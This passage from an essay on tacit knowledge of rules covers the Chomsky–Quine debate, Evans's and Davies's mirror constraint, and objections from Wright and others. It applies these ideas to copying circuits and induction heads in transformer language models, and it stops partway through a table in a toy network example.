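# Tacit Knowledge of Rules and the Mirror Constraint in Transformer Copying Circuits

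## Rules, knowledge of rules, and how a transformer predicts text

Tacit knowledge of a rule shapes what a person does even though they cannot state the rule. Philosophers of language took up the idea in the 1960s, when linguists proposed that every speaker of English has tacit knowledge of a large body of grammatical rules. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what this knowledge consists of. In the 1980s, Gareth Evans and Martin Davies sought to explain it in terms of causes inside the speaker, an approach that can also apply to machines. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are a good test case because researchers can trace some of what a small one does to particular parts.

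Transformers are good at copying. Suppose a story introduces a boat called the *Velvet Anvil*. The two words rarely appear together in ordinary English, yet when "Velvet" comes up again, the model gives "Anvil" a high probability. In general, given the sequence A B … A, the model predicts B.

Two models could both do this in different ways. One contains a single mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and promotes whatever came next. The other contains a list with an entry for every ordered pair of words, such as "velvet" and "anvil" or "salt" and "pepper". With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, the list would need 2.5 billion entries, which is impractical but possible. The two models would make the same predictions on every text, so if the first applies a rule and the second doesn't, the difference must lie in something other than their predictions.

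### Conformity, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge

Both models conform to the copying rule. Conformity is behaviour that fits a rule, whatever produces it, so it doesn't require knowledge of the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who rounds a corner without falling. The cyclist's movement fits certain equations of physics, but the cyclist doesn't need to know them. The same behaviour can also fit several rules. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and fit a rule about slit and round pupils equally well. The two rules give different answers for a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils, so testing the network on that picture would show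 which rule better describes its answers. The test would not identify anything inside the network that produces them.

Explicit knowledge of a rule requires much more. A person has it if they act on the rule and can state it. A machine has it if its memory holds the rule as a statement and its program retrieves that statement while running, as when a question-answering program looks up the entry "Paris is the capital of France". Budding denies that neural networks have explicit knowledge, because numerical weights determine how they handle an input, and those weights do not generally correspond one-to-one with rules.

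On Davies's 1990 account, which Budding applies to language models, a system that tacitly knows a rule must contain a common state that explains the many transitions from input to output that the rule covers, but it need not contain a statement of the rule. A model with a single copying mechanism looks like a candidate for tacit knowledge, but a model with a list of input-output pairs does not, since each entry explains only one pair.

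Whether such a state counts as knowledge is debatable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Davies, lists three ways in which tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge: the knower cannot bring it to consciousness, has only a tacit grasp of the concepts in it, and cannot combine it with other knowledge to draw conclusions. Philosophers also often tie knowledge to justified belief, and it would be odd to say that a speaker who has never heard of noun phrases has beliefs about them. Budding sets this dispute aside and keeps the causal part of the notion, which is the interesting part for a network and does not depend on whether the state is called knowledge.

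### Chomsky's grammar and Quine's challenge

Tacit knowledge became famous through Noam Chomsky's claim, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), that every speaker "has mastered and internalized a generative grammar". A generative grammar is a system of explicit rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. Speakers may be unaware of these rules, unable to become aware of them, and wrong about them when asked. Chomsky called this knowledge competence and distinguished it from performance, the actual use of language, with its false starts and lapses of memory.

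Chomsky's examples show why he thought speakers must have this knowledge. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" differ in structure, though they look alike. Longer versions show the difference. "I expected a specialist to examine John" is true exactly when "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" is true. With "persuaded" in both sentences, either can be true without the other, because a different person is persuaded in each. English speakers can see this when they compare the sentences, without learning anything new about the language. Chomsky admitted that his earlier sketches of English grammar had missed the difference.

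He wrote that the steps by which a grammar derives a sentence imply nothing about the steps a speaker goes through in producing or understanding it, which are a matter for a theory of performance. This caution is reasonable, but if a derivation doesn't describe what happens in the speaker, it is hard to see what makes one derivation right and another derivation of the same sentence wrong.

*Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine 1970, reprinted 1972) addresses this gap directly. Quine imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one on the Latin model and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, that pick out exactly the same infinite set of strings as sentences. He calls such grammars "extensionally equivalent". Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up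 sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine treats guiding as a matter of cause and effect, and he allows it only where the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers but do not guide it.

Chomsky needed something in between, guidance by rules that the speaker cannot state. Quine accepted that people do not learn their sentences one at a time and must have some unconscious habit for building new ones. But he found it obscure to claim further that a native speaker unconsciously has one of two equivalent grammars and not the other.

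Quine argued that talk of what speakers tacitly know adds something only where two grammars are about equally manageable. One might reply that simplicity is enough to identify the true grammar, because any rival would be hopelessly contorted. But then linguists can keep choosing the simplest grammar that fits, as they always have, and talk of tacit knowledge adds nothing. Mathematics gave Quine reason to expect cases where two grammars are about equally manageable, because different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems.

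Quine also gave a small example, in which one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. He argued that asking speakers which division is the real one won't help, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. He wanted the difference between the grammars to be linked to speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways. Speakers' verdicts on which strings are sentences cannot supply that link, since equivalent grammars agree on every verdict, but he allowed that their readiness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others might supply it. He thought nobody had yet said what would count as having one grammar rather than another, but he did not declare tacit grammar impossible.

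*Aspects* contains the beginnings of an answer. Chomsky granted there that conflicting theories can cover the same data, and proposed favouring the grammar that a child with the right innate assumptions would select on the evidence the child hears. This brings in facts about learning as well as facts about sentences, but it leaves open what it is for the child, once grown, to have that grammar in mind and not its equivalent. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, and then argues against it.

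The same difficulty comes up for theories of meaning. Some philosophers describe a language with axioms that give the meanings of words and imply theorems about whole sentences. Several sets of axioms can imply the same theorems. Evans answered that the causal structure inside the speaker determines which set the speaker tacitly knows.

Quine's behavioural standard cannot distinguish the two copying models, because they make the same prediction on every text and so have the same dispositions to predict. But experimenters can also look inside a network. They can inspect all its weights and rerun it on the same text with one part of the network altered, which nobody can do with a person.

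### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it predicts the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights over a very large amount of text to improve its predictions.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for that token. Each position in the text then has a running vector, which starts as the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the vector at any stage is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless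 a later layer cancels it. The vector may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so it has room for several pieces of information at once, including information about tokens at other positions.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. Take a head at work on position *i*. It multiplies the running vector there by a matrix of weights to get a query, *q_i*. From each position *j*, up to and including *i*, it computes a key, *k_j*, and a value, *v_j*, in the same manner with two further matrices. The product *q_i · k_j* is a score for how well position *j* matches. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights, *A_ij*, which sum to one. The head then adds to the running vector at position *i* the quantity

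W_O × (sum over *j* of *A_ij* *v_j*),

where W_O is one more matrix. Queries and keys settle which positions the head reads from. Values and the output matrix settle what it carries across. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, so that a head could keep its manner of choosing positions and carry something quite different.

Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and independently add their results to the running vector. Most transformers also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their smallest models to keep the analysis tractable. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the running vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A head promotes a token when it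 adds to that token's logit.

The number of layers affects what a transformer can compute. With no layers, the model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce the statistics of which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention it can also use an earlier token, and Elhage and colleagues found that such a model amounts to a set of look-up tables over triples. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. These tables are not strictly lists, because their entries share parts. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", a mistake that a list with independent entries could avoid.

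In a two-layer transformer, heads in the upper layer can use what heads in the lower layer have written. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm", and their main evidence is copying.

### The copying rule

The rule is to raise the probability that token B comes next if the current token is A and A came immediately before B earlier in the same text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hold that the rule applies to any tokens A and B, and contrast it with a fixed table of statistics about which tokens go together. They call the attention head that does the copying an induction head. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the two heads form the copying circuit.

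Ordinary prose is a poor test of the rule, because a model that had only learned which words usually follow which would often give the same answer. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, "sat" is a decent guess even without the rule. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their two-layer model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens repeated three times, so that learned statistics would be useless. At each repeated token, the induction heads still picked out the token that had followed it earlier. Olsson and colleagues later included performance on repeated random sequences in their definition of an induction head.

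This is strong evidence of conformity, and it rules out a table compiled from common word pairs. It does not by itself rule out the complete list of 2.5 billion entries, which would also pass the random-token test. The conformity is imperfect, though. Olsson and colleagues report that real heads fit the definition to varying degrees, and say that some may specialise in certain kinds of A or B. If A has been followed once by B and once by C, the rule as worded favours both without ranking them. Several more exact rules could rank them, and all of these would agree wherever A has had only one successor.

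### Two meanings of "systematic"

The systematicity of thought is the claim that the capacity to think one thought comes with the capacity to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this claim in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) to argue that neural networks could explain thought only by implementing a classical symbol system.

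Davies uses the term "causal systematicity" for a property of processing. A process is causally systematic, relative to some pattern, when the transitions that share the pattern also share a causal explanation. A machine with unconnected mechanisms for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have both capacities but lack causal systematicity, because the capacities would have no common cause. A circuit that did all its copying through one mechanism would be causally systematic relative to the copying pattern, even in a model that had no thoughts.

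## The mirror constraint of Evans and Davies

Davies built his account of tacit knowledge on Evans's answer to Quine's challenge. According to Johnson and Lepore's *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, the philosopher Crispin Wright had raised a version of the challenge against theories of meaning, and Evans replied to it in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). The reply uses an invented language small enough to count everything in it.

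### A language of a hundred sentences

The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "bald" and *G* means "happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

A listiform theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom gives the meaning of *Fa*, another gives the meaning of *Fb*, and nothing in the theory connects them. An articulated theory has ten axioms for the names and ten for the predicates, and derives the meaning of each sentence from these. Evans's version also has an axiom about what it means to join a name to a predicate. The derivation for *Fa* goes like this:

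- The name *a* refers to John.
- An object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
- So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

The two theories agree about all 100 sentences, so anyone who understands the language conforms to both. But Evans thought one theory could be right about a given speaker and the other wrong.

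He proposed that tacitly knowing a theory means having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. The disposition for *a*, a name for John, concerns how the speaker responds to *a* in combination with any predicate. Suppose the speaker tacitly knows that an object satisfies *G* if and only if it is happy. On hearing *Ga*, the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is happy. Similarly, the disposition for a predicate concerns how the speaker responds to it in combination with any name. If someone tacitly knows that *F* applies to bald things and that a certain name refers to Harry, then on hearing *F* joined to that name, they will judge that the utterance is true if and only if Harry is bald.

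This doesn't yet separate the two theories, because a person who had memorised the hundred meanings one at a time would also correctly judge every sentence containing *a*. Evans therefore wanted dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense. Having such a disposition means being in some underlying state, presumably a brain state, that causes the whole pattern of judgements.

Choosing between the theories then means choosing between two claims about causes, which Wright (1986) states numerically in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* If the listiform theory is right about a speaker, the speaker has 100 separate states, each explaining the response to one sentence. If the articulated theory is right, Evans expected 20 states. Two together explain the response to any given sentence, and each contributes to the responses to ten sentences.

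### Shared axioms and shared causes

Davies turned this into a general condition, the mirror constraint. If a theory derives several results from the same axiom, a single state of the speaker must help cause all the corresponding judgements. The derivations for *Fa*, *Ga* and *Ha* all use the axiom that *a* refers to John. So if a speaker tacitly knows the articulated theory, one state must be a causal common factor in the speaker's judgements about all ten sentences that contain *a*.

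The match must also hold from causes to axioms. No two derivations in the listiform theory share an axiom, so a condition that ran only from axioms to causes would require nothing of someone said to know the list, and every competent speaker would count as knowing it. Evans ruled this out by requiring 100 separate states for knowledge of the list. If a speaker's responses to the ten sentences about John have a common cause, the list is the wrong theory of that speaker, because it has no axiom shared by those sentences.

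The constraint concerns which judgements have a common cause. It doesn't require the speaker to work through a derivation line by line, so it is compatible with Chomsky's caution about derivations.

Davies gave another example, about reading aloud strings of three letters. Any of five letters can fill each place, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. Fifteen letter-sound rules cover their pronunciation, one for each letter in each place. A rule for an initial *b*, for example, applies to 25 strings, because there are five choices for the middle letter and five for the last. Each string falls under three rules.

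Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings correctly. Syst has 15 internal states, one for each rule. Three of these states together produce each pronunciation, and the state for an initial *b* helps produce 25 of them. List has 125 states, each linking one whole string to one whole pronunciation. *Bad* and *bat* start with the same letter and the same sound, but List's responses to them have no common cause. Both readers conform to the 15 rules, but on Davies's account only Syst tacitly knows them. List works like the copying model with 2.5 billion entries, on a smaller scale.

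### Acquisition, loss and revision

Syst and List read every string alike, so evidence of the difference between them has to come from something other than their finished readings. Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle such questions outright. In the meantime, he suggested looking at how speakers acquire and lose their understanding of sentences. Johnson and Lepore mention that he also suggested that experiments on how people perceive sentence structure might help. Davies added evidence from revision, or how speakers change their understanding.

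Acquisition is the easiest case to picture. Five well-chosen strings are enough to show every letter in every place. A learner who hears only those five read aloud and can then read the other 120 has evidently learned something more general than five pronunciations. In Evans's language, a speaker who has met *Fb* and *Ga* and understands *Fa* on first hearing it gives the same kind of evidence.

This evidence is indirect, though, because a learner could work out the general rules from five strings, use them to write out a list of 125 separate entries, and then forget the rules.

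What a reader loses after an injury is evidence about the finished state. If an injury destroys Syst's state for an initial *b*, Syst can no longer read 25 strings. If it also destroys the state for a final *t*, the total rises to 45, because five strings begin with *b* and end with *t*. If an injury damages one of List's states, List loses a single string. Like Syst, a speaker of Evans's language who tacitly knows the articulated theory and forgets *a* loses ten sentences at once.

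Davies himself showed that a pattern of loss can mislead. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his imagined speaker, who stores the hundred meanings separately in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and we can picture one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the flow to the row for *a* stops, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, just as someone who had lost the axiom for *a* would, even though this speaker has only a list.

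The case is awkward for both the constraint and the evidence, because the flow of nutrient to a row is a common cause of ten judgements. Davies replied that this cause is not sensitive to the information in the cells, since the nutrient would sustain the row equally well if the cells contained gibberish. He concluded that a common cause alone is not enough for tacit knowledge and that the cause must be more closely tied to the information.

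We can test for that tie by looking at revision. Suppose people around the speaker start using *a* to refer to Mary, and the speaker hears three sentences used this way. If a single state supplies John to all ten sentences, changing that state changes all ten, including the seven the speaker has not yet heard used this way. A speaker with the nutrient-fed memory can change three cells and leave the other seven as they were. Syst and List would differ in the same way if the pronunciation of an initial *b* changed.

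*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that someone could invent a nutrient story for revision too, and one can. If the memory had a device that rewrote a whole row whenever three of its cells changed, the speaker would revise like someone who tacitly knows the articulated theory. But each judgement would still come from its own cell, and removing the device would not disturb any of the hundred judgements. So this speaker would pass the test of revision but fail the mirror constraint. Revision is good evidence of a common cause, but it isn't what having a common cause consists in.

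A harder complaint to answer, from the same post, is that Davies gave no full account of what it is for a state to carry information. He needed one because he had used that notion to exclude the nutrient.

### A difference of five per cent

Evans's articulated theory has 21 axioms, but he counted only 20 states, and Wright based a criticism on this mismatch. Without the axiom about joining names to predicates, the theory would not entail the meaning of any sentence. Yet a speaker with Evans's dispositions for all the names and predicates already understands every sentence and needs no further disposition. If the axioms simply describe the speaker's dispositions, this one "ought to be redundant". Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory interpretation of the theory's axioms.

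Davies took up the problem in 1987, in an article whose title asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter. The difference is between the theory with 21 axioms and another theory of Evans's language with 20. The second theory has the same ten axioms for names, but it needs no separate axiom for combining names with predicates, because each predicate's axiom covers this. Its axiom for *F* is that a sentence joining a name to *F* is true if and only if the object that the name refers to is bald. The axiom for *G* has the same form, with "happy" in place of "bald".

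Both theories are articulated and give the right meaning for every sentence, but under the mirror constraint they imply different things about the speaker. Every derivation in the 21-axiom theory uses the axiom about combining, so a speaker who tacitly knows that theory must have one state that contributes to all 100 judgements. A speaker who tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory has no such state. Each of that speaker's ten separate predicate states includes the ability to combine its own predicate with a name.

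Acquisition and loss do little to distinguish the two theories. On either theory, someone who knows *b* and learns *F* can understand *Fb*, and someone who loses a name or a predicate loses ten sentences. A speaker could lose the separate ability to combine words, but every sentence depends on it, so the speaker would lose the whole language. An observer would find it hard to tell this from the loss of all the words.

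Davies proposed looking at how a speaker's understanding changes when the language does. Suppose people begin to use these sentences to talk about the past, so that *Fa* comes to mean that John was bald, and a speaker adjusts after hearing the new use in some sentences containing *F* or *G*. If the speaker has a single state for combining names with predicates, the adjustment will carry over to all 100 sentences, including those with *H*, which the speaker has not yet heard in the new use. If each predicate has its own way of combining, only the 20 sentences with *F* or *G* will change. A thoughtful speaker might notice the pattern and change the rest deliberately, so the test should count only changes that spread without such reasoning.

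This is a fair reply to Wright. Evans's 20 states match the axioms of the 20-axiom theory one to one, and a speaker with one further state for combining would match the 21-axiom theory. Evans seems to have paired his dispositions with the wrong theory, but this is a mistake about the example and does not undermine the constraint.

### A list with causal notes, and a circle

Wright also raised a deeper criticism, asking why we should use a theory whose axioms are about meaning if the aim is to describe the causal structure behind the speaker's judgements. Suppose that patterns of acquisition and loss show that the speaker's competence with the ten sentences containing *a* has a common cause. We could record this without an articulated theory, by keeping the list of 100 meanings and adding a note that a single state helps explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*.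 The note would be about causes and would not mention John or reference.

Davies's example of the nutrient-fed memory suggests an answer. The list, together with Wright's note, is true of a speaker with such a memory, because the nutrient supply to a row helps explain competence with all ten sentences. But it is equally true of a speaker who tacitly knows the articulated theory, so it doesn't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, one would have to add that the shared state carries the information that *a* refers to John, which is what the articulated theory's axiom states.

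Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, also defended the mirror constraint against Wright. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if it has to yield the meanings of sentences to be satisfactory, whatever its axioms state. That seems right about the theory, but it does less to show that the speaker's own state concerns what *a* refers to rather than the sound or shape of *a*, which was part of Wright's worry. The worry has less force for rules like the copying rule, which mention only tokens and their order.

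Wright also found a circle in Evans's definitions. Evans explained tacit knowledge of a name by what a speaker will judge given tacit knowledge of a predicate, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by what the speaker will judge given tacit knowledge of a name, so nobody could understand either definition without already understanding the other. Wright allowed that this might be harmless in some respects, since to understand a name is to be able to understand sentences containing it, given an understanding of the rest of the sentence. But he thought that a description of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do, and when. He compared Evans's definitions to a definition of ductility in metals that mentions other dispositions, which can themselves be described only by mentioning ductility.

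Davies's formulation avoids the circle by defining tacit knowledge of a whole theory at once, in terms of the speaker's judgements about whole sentences and the causes those judgements share. An investigator can list the judgements without first deciding what the speaker tacitly knows about any name or predicate, and then look for states that cause several of those judgements.

### Pigeons, cranes and stomachs

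Wright proposed an alternative, based on how homing pigeons find their way back from unfamiliar places. A theorist could write a programme that takes descriptions of what a pigeon can sense at a location and gives instructions about what to fly towards. This is an information-processing problem that the theorist can solve without experiments. Biologists could then find out whether pigeons embody the programme, without having to suppose that pigeons know it. Wright suggested that philosophers write theories of meaning in the same way and leave scientists to discover whether speakers embody them.

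Wright thought his proposal was closer to what philosophers do. They base their theories on their own sense of what sentences mean and rarely look at data on how people acquire or lose a language. If Evans were right, they would need such data even to decide which kinds of expression a theory should recognise. On Wright's proposal, an axiom would not need its own disposition, or even its own physical state.

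Miller argues that this alternative presupposes the mirror constraint. If two different homing programmes would send a pigeon the same way, something must make it the case that the pigeon embodies one rather than the other. Wright required the programme to have a finite basis, because nobody understands how to build a computer that contains infinitely many independent pieces of information. This requirement can't decide between the two theories of Evans's language, because the list of 100 axioms and the articulated theory with 21 are both finite. Something about how causes are arranged inside the system has to decide between them, and the mirror constraint is a proposal about what that is. Wright acknowledged that the notion of embodying information urgently needed clarification.

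A different worry is that Evans's conditions are too easy to meet. Jon Cogburn, in *Inferentialism and Tacit Knowledge* (2004), gives the example of a crane, which responds to the air in flight by moving its wings. A theory of aeronautics could predict which movements will keep it up. If matching the right outputs to the right inputs were enough, the crane would tacitly know aeronautics.

This is a good objection to any account that looks only at inputs and outputs. Johnson and Lepore discuss one such account, Jerry Fodor's from 1968. Fodor argued roughly that if a machine running through a series of operations gives the best simulation of something an organism can do, the organism tacitly knows that series. Johnson and Lepore point out that there are infinitely many ways to produce the same behaviour, so Fodor needs to explain what makes one simulation better than another.

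The crane example is not an objection to the mirror constraint, because the constraint concerns what happens between input and output. Aeronautics derives its results from general principles about lift, drag and the like. To know aeronautics tacitly, the crane would need a single state that played the role of the principle about lift in every situation where the theory uses that principle. A crane that relied on the shape of its wings and many separate reflexes would fly just as well but would not meet this condition.

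But suppose biologists did find such states in the crane. Davies could then either accept that it tacitly knows some aeronautics or add a further condition that excludes it. His requirement that the shared cause be sensitive to information is a start on such a condition, though the crane might well meet it. Accepting that the crane has tacit knowledge would be absurd if this required it to believe the theory, but not if tacit knowledge is as undemanding a notion as Evans thought.

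Johnson and Lepore discuss a cruder objection of the same kind, about digestion. People cannot explain how they sort sentences from non-sentences, but they cannot explain how their stomachs sort good food from bad either. If the first ability requires tacit knowledge, the objection goes, so should digestion. The usual reply is that the best theory of language use includes a representation of rules among the causes of what people do, while the best theory of digestion does not. Whether this is so depends on what investigators find in the brain and the stomach, and reflecting on the two abilities will not settle it.

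### Why tacit states are not beliefs

Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms of a theory of meaning. His argument, as Wright retells it, starts from a rat that fell ill after eating a certain food and now avoids it. What one might casually call the rat's belief that the food is poisonous only ever leads it to avoid that food.

As Evans put it, a belief is "at the service of" many projects. A person who believes that something is poisonous may keep it away from their family, feed it to them, take a little more of it each day to build up resistance, or take a moderate dose to get out of an obligation. What they do depends on their other beliefs and what they want.

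Tacit knowledge that *a* refers to John serves only one project, speaking and understanding the language. Wright could think of no desire that would lead a speaker to use it for anything else. By contrast, a linguist who knows the axiom explicitly can lie about it, agree with it or keep quiet about it. Wright also considered whether speakers might intend to follow the axioms without believing them. He doubted it, because intentions are flexible in much the same way as beliefs. When one way of reaching a goal fails, people look for another, and nothing like this seems to happen with the axioms.

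Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a similar distinction for psychology in general. He used the word "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. According to Stich, people can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them, but not their subdoxastic states. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs, whereas a subdoxastic state can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

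Stich illustrated the point with a rule of grammar. Suppose the part of a person's mind that processes language has stored a rule, and the person comes to believe that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The person will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although someone who believed the rule probably would.

Another example comes from Julesz's work on depth perception. He showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Some state of the visual system presumably registers the shift, but the viewers could not say why they saw depth or use information about the shift in reasoning about anything else.

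A state could in principle have one of the two marks of belief without the other. A blog post with the same title as Stich's article, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers a person who is conscious of a rule of syntax and ready to judge that it holds, but does not draw the conclusion about Chomsky. It is hard to say whether this person believes the rule. Evans's axioms are an easier case, because in ordinary speakers they have neither mark.

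The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued for a much wider notion of belief. He held that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards. If only beliefs can enter into inferences, then every state along the way is a belief, including the stimulation of the retina. Stich agreed that perception probably involves inference at these early stages, but he gave up the assumption that only beliefs can enter into inferences. He added that calling all these states beliefs would not remove the differences between them, and psychologists would need a new word for the states that people now call beliefs.

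*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that tacit knowledge of this kind "isn't any form of knowledge", partly because it gives speakers no reasons for what they say. Evans had already conceded that it is a different kind of state from what people ordinarily call belief and knowledge.

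## Why Davies denied that neural networks know rules, and the replies

Evans wrote about human speakers, but Davies soon asked whether the neural networks of the 1980s could meet the same standard. Researchers called connectionists had begun to model the mind with networks of simple units. A unit's activity depends on the activity of the units connected to it and on the weights of those connections. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody writes rules into the network.

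Linguists and psychologists often begin with a competence theory, which specifies what someone can do but not how they do it. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, classical cognitive scientists expect the actual processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of such a theory, but connectionist work departs from this expectation. A network might do what the theory describes without knowing the theory, even tacitly.

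In 1989, for example, Seidenberg and McClelland presented a network that learned to pronounce written English words, and they argued that systems of rules capture English spelling poorly. If such a network can also pronounce invented words, it conforms at least roughly to rules about letters and sounds. It must be doing more than looking up words, because it would have no entry for an invented one. But this doesn't show that it resembles Davies's reader Syst, who has one internal state for each rule.

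### Three conditions for tacit knowledge

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. A coin sorter illustrates all three. Coins roll down a ramp past holes of increasing size, and each drops through the first hole wide enough.

Semantic description requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent or register something. Neither Davies nor Budding says in detail what this takes. Budding thinks language models meet the condition because the words that go in and come out refer to things by convention. Coins also have their values by convention, so we can describe the machine as sending five-cent coins to the five-cent tray.

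Causal systematicity is the mirror constraint applied to one pattern at a time. Davies asked whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the transitions that fit the pattern. In the sorter, every five-cent coin reaches its tray because of the same hole. Budding gives the example of a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It is causally systematic if one internal factor produces "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another produces "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without being causally systematic.

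A common cause must also match the right pattern. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because every horse picture in its training data had a watermark. Its correct answers had a common cause, but that cause was a response to watermarks, so the classifier could easily mislabel an unwatermarked picture of a horse.

For Davies, inputs have syntactic structure when those with the same meaning share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. This sense of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar. In the sorter, the property is diameter. The holes sort coins by size, not value, so five-cent coins of very different sizes would fall through different holes.

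This condition is closely tied to causal systematicity, because one mechanism can handle all the inputs with a certain meaning only if something physical about those inputs engages it. A system whose inputs lack any such property therefore can't be causally systematic. Davies also used this link in an argument for a language of thought.

None of these conditions requires a stored sentence. The coin sorter contains no statement that coins of a certain diameter are worth five cents. Likewise, a processor that turned every initial *b* into the right sound would be enough for tacit knowledge of that rule, even if the rule were written nowhere. So the absence of written rules in a network's weights is no evidence against tacit knowledge, and Davies did not use it as evidence.

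Budding considers two other ways to separate tacit from explicit knowledge. The first depends on the observer, since a rule is explicit if a programmer can read it off a system's code or database, and tacit if finding it takes a lot of interpretive work. By the second, knowledge is explicit if anyone could, even in principle, describe the relevant causal structure in meaningful terms. If researchers can identify a network's rule for making verbs agree with their subjects, the network's knowledge would be tacit by the first standard and explicit by the second. Davies's contrast between a processor and a stored statement seems preferable here, because a network's knowledge should not change from tacit to explicit when researchers' tools improve.

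### Coffee in a cup, in a can and on a tree

Davies's case against networks, made in 1989 and again in 1990, concerns how they represent things. In a classical computer program, the symbol for coffee has the same form wherever it occurs. In many connectionist networks, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with context.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who defended connectionism, illustrated this with coffee. He started with the units that are active for a cup with coffee and removed those that are active for a cup without coffee. The remaining units represent coffee, but as a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction leaves units for dry granules in the case of a can of coffee, and units for something growing on branches in the case of a coffee tree. These patterns have a family resemblance, but no single part has to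 appear in all of them. Smolensky used the term "dimension shift" for the move from everyday concepts such as coffee to the finer features that the units represent.

Davies's argument then runs as follows:

1. A network tacitly knows a rule about coffee only if a single component helps to explain every transition that the rule covers.
2. A single component can do this only if all the inputs about coffee share a physical property that engages it.
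3. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for coffee changes with the context, so the inputs share no such property.
4. The network therefore does not, strictly speaking, have tacit knowledge of the rule.

Davies denied that networks strictly speaking have tacit knowledge, but he accepted that describing them as having it could be approximately true. The patterns for coffee overlap, so the network will process them in overlapping ways, and it may be roughly true that one factor explains them all. Davies concluded that connectionism would have a problem if human cognition turned out to be strictly systematic.

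Davies also described the problem in terms of modularity. A modular theory has separate parts for separate matters, and a system may or may not have matching parts at a given level of description. He placed the basic description of a network, in terms of units and weights, between the levels of psychological processing and nerve cells. He thought that networks described at this intermediate level typically lack the separate parts one would expect from a modular theory.

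The argument's weak point is in its third premise, which infers that because the patterns change, they have no property in common. A small made-up network shows why this inference is weak. It has four units, each either active (1) or inactive (0). A fifth unit adds up their activity, with weights of 1, ½, ½ and 1, and becomes active if the total is at least 1.

| Input | Roasted smell | Hot liquid | Dry granules | Berries | Weighted total |
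|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Coffee in a can | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1½ |
| Coffee on a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea in a cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

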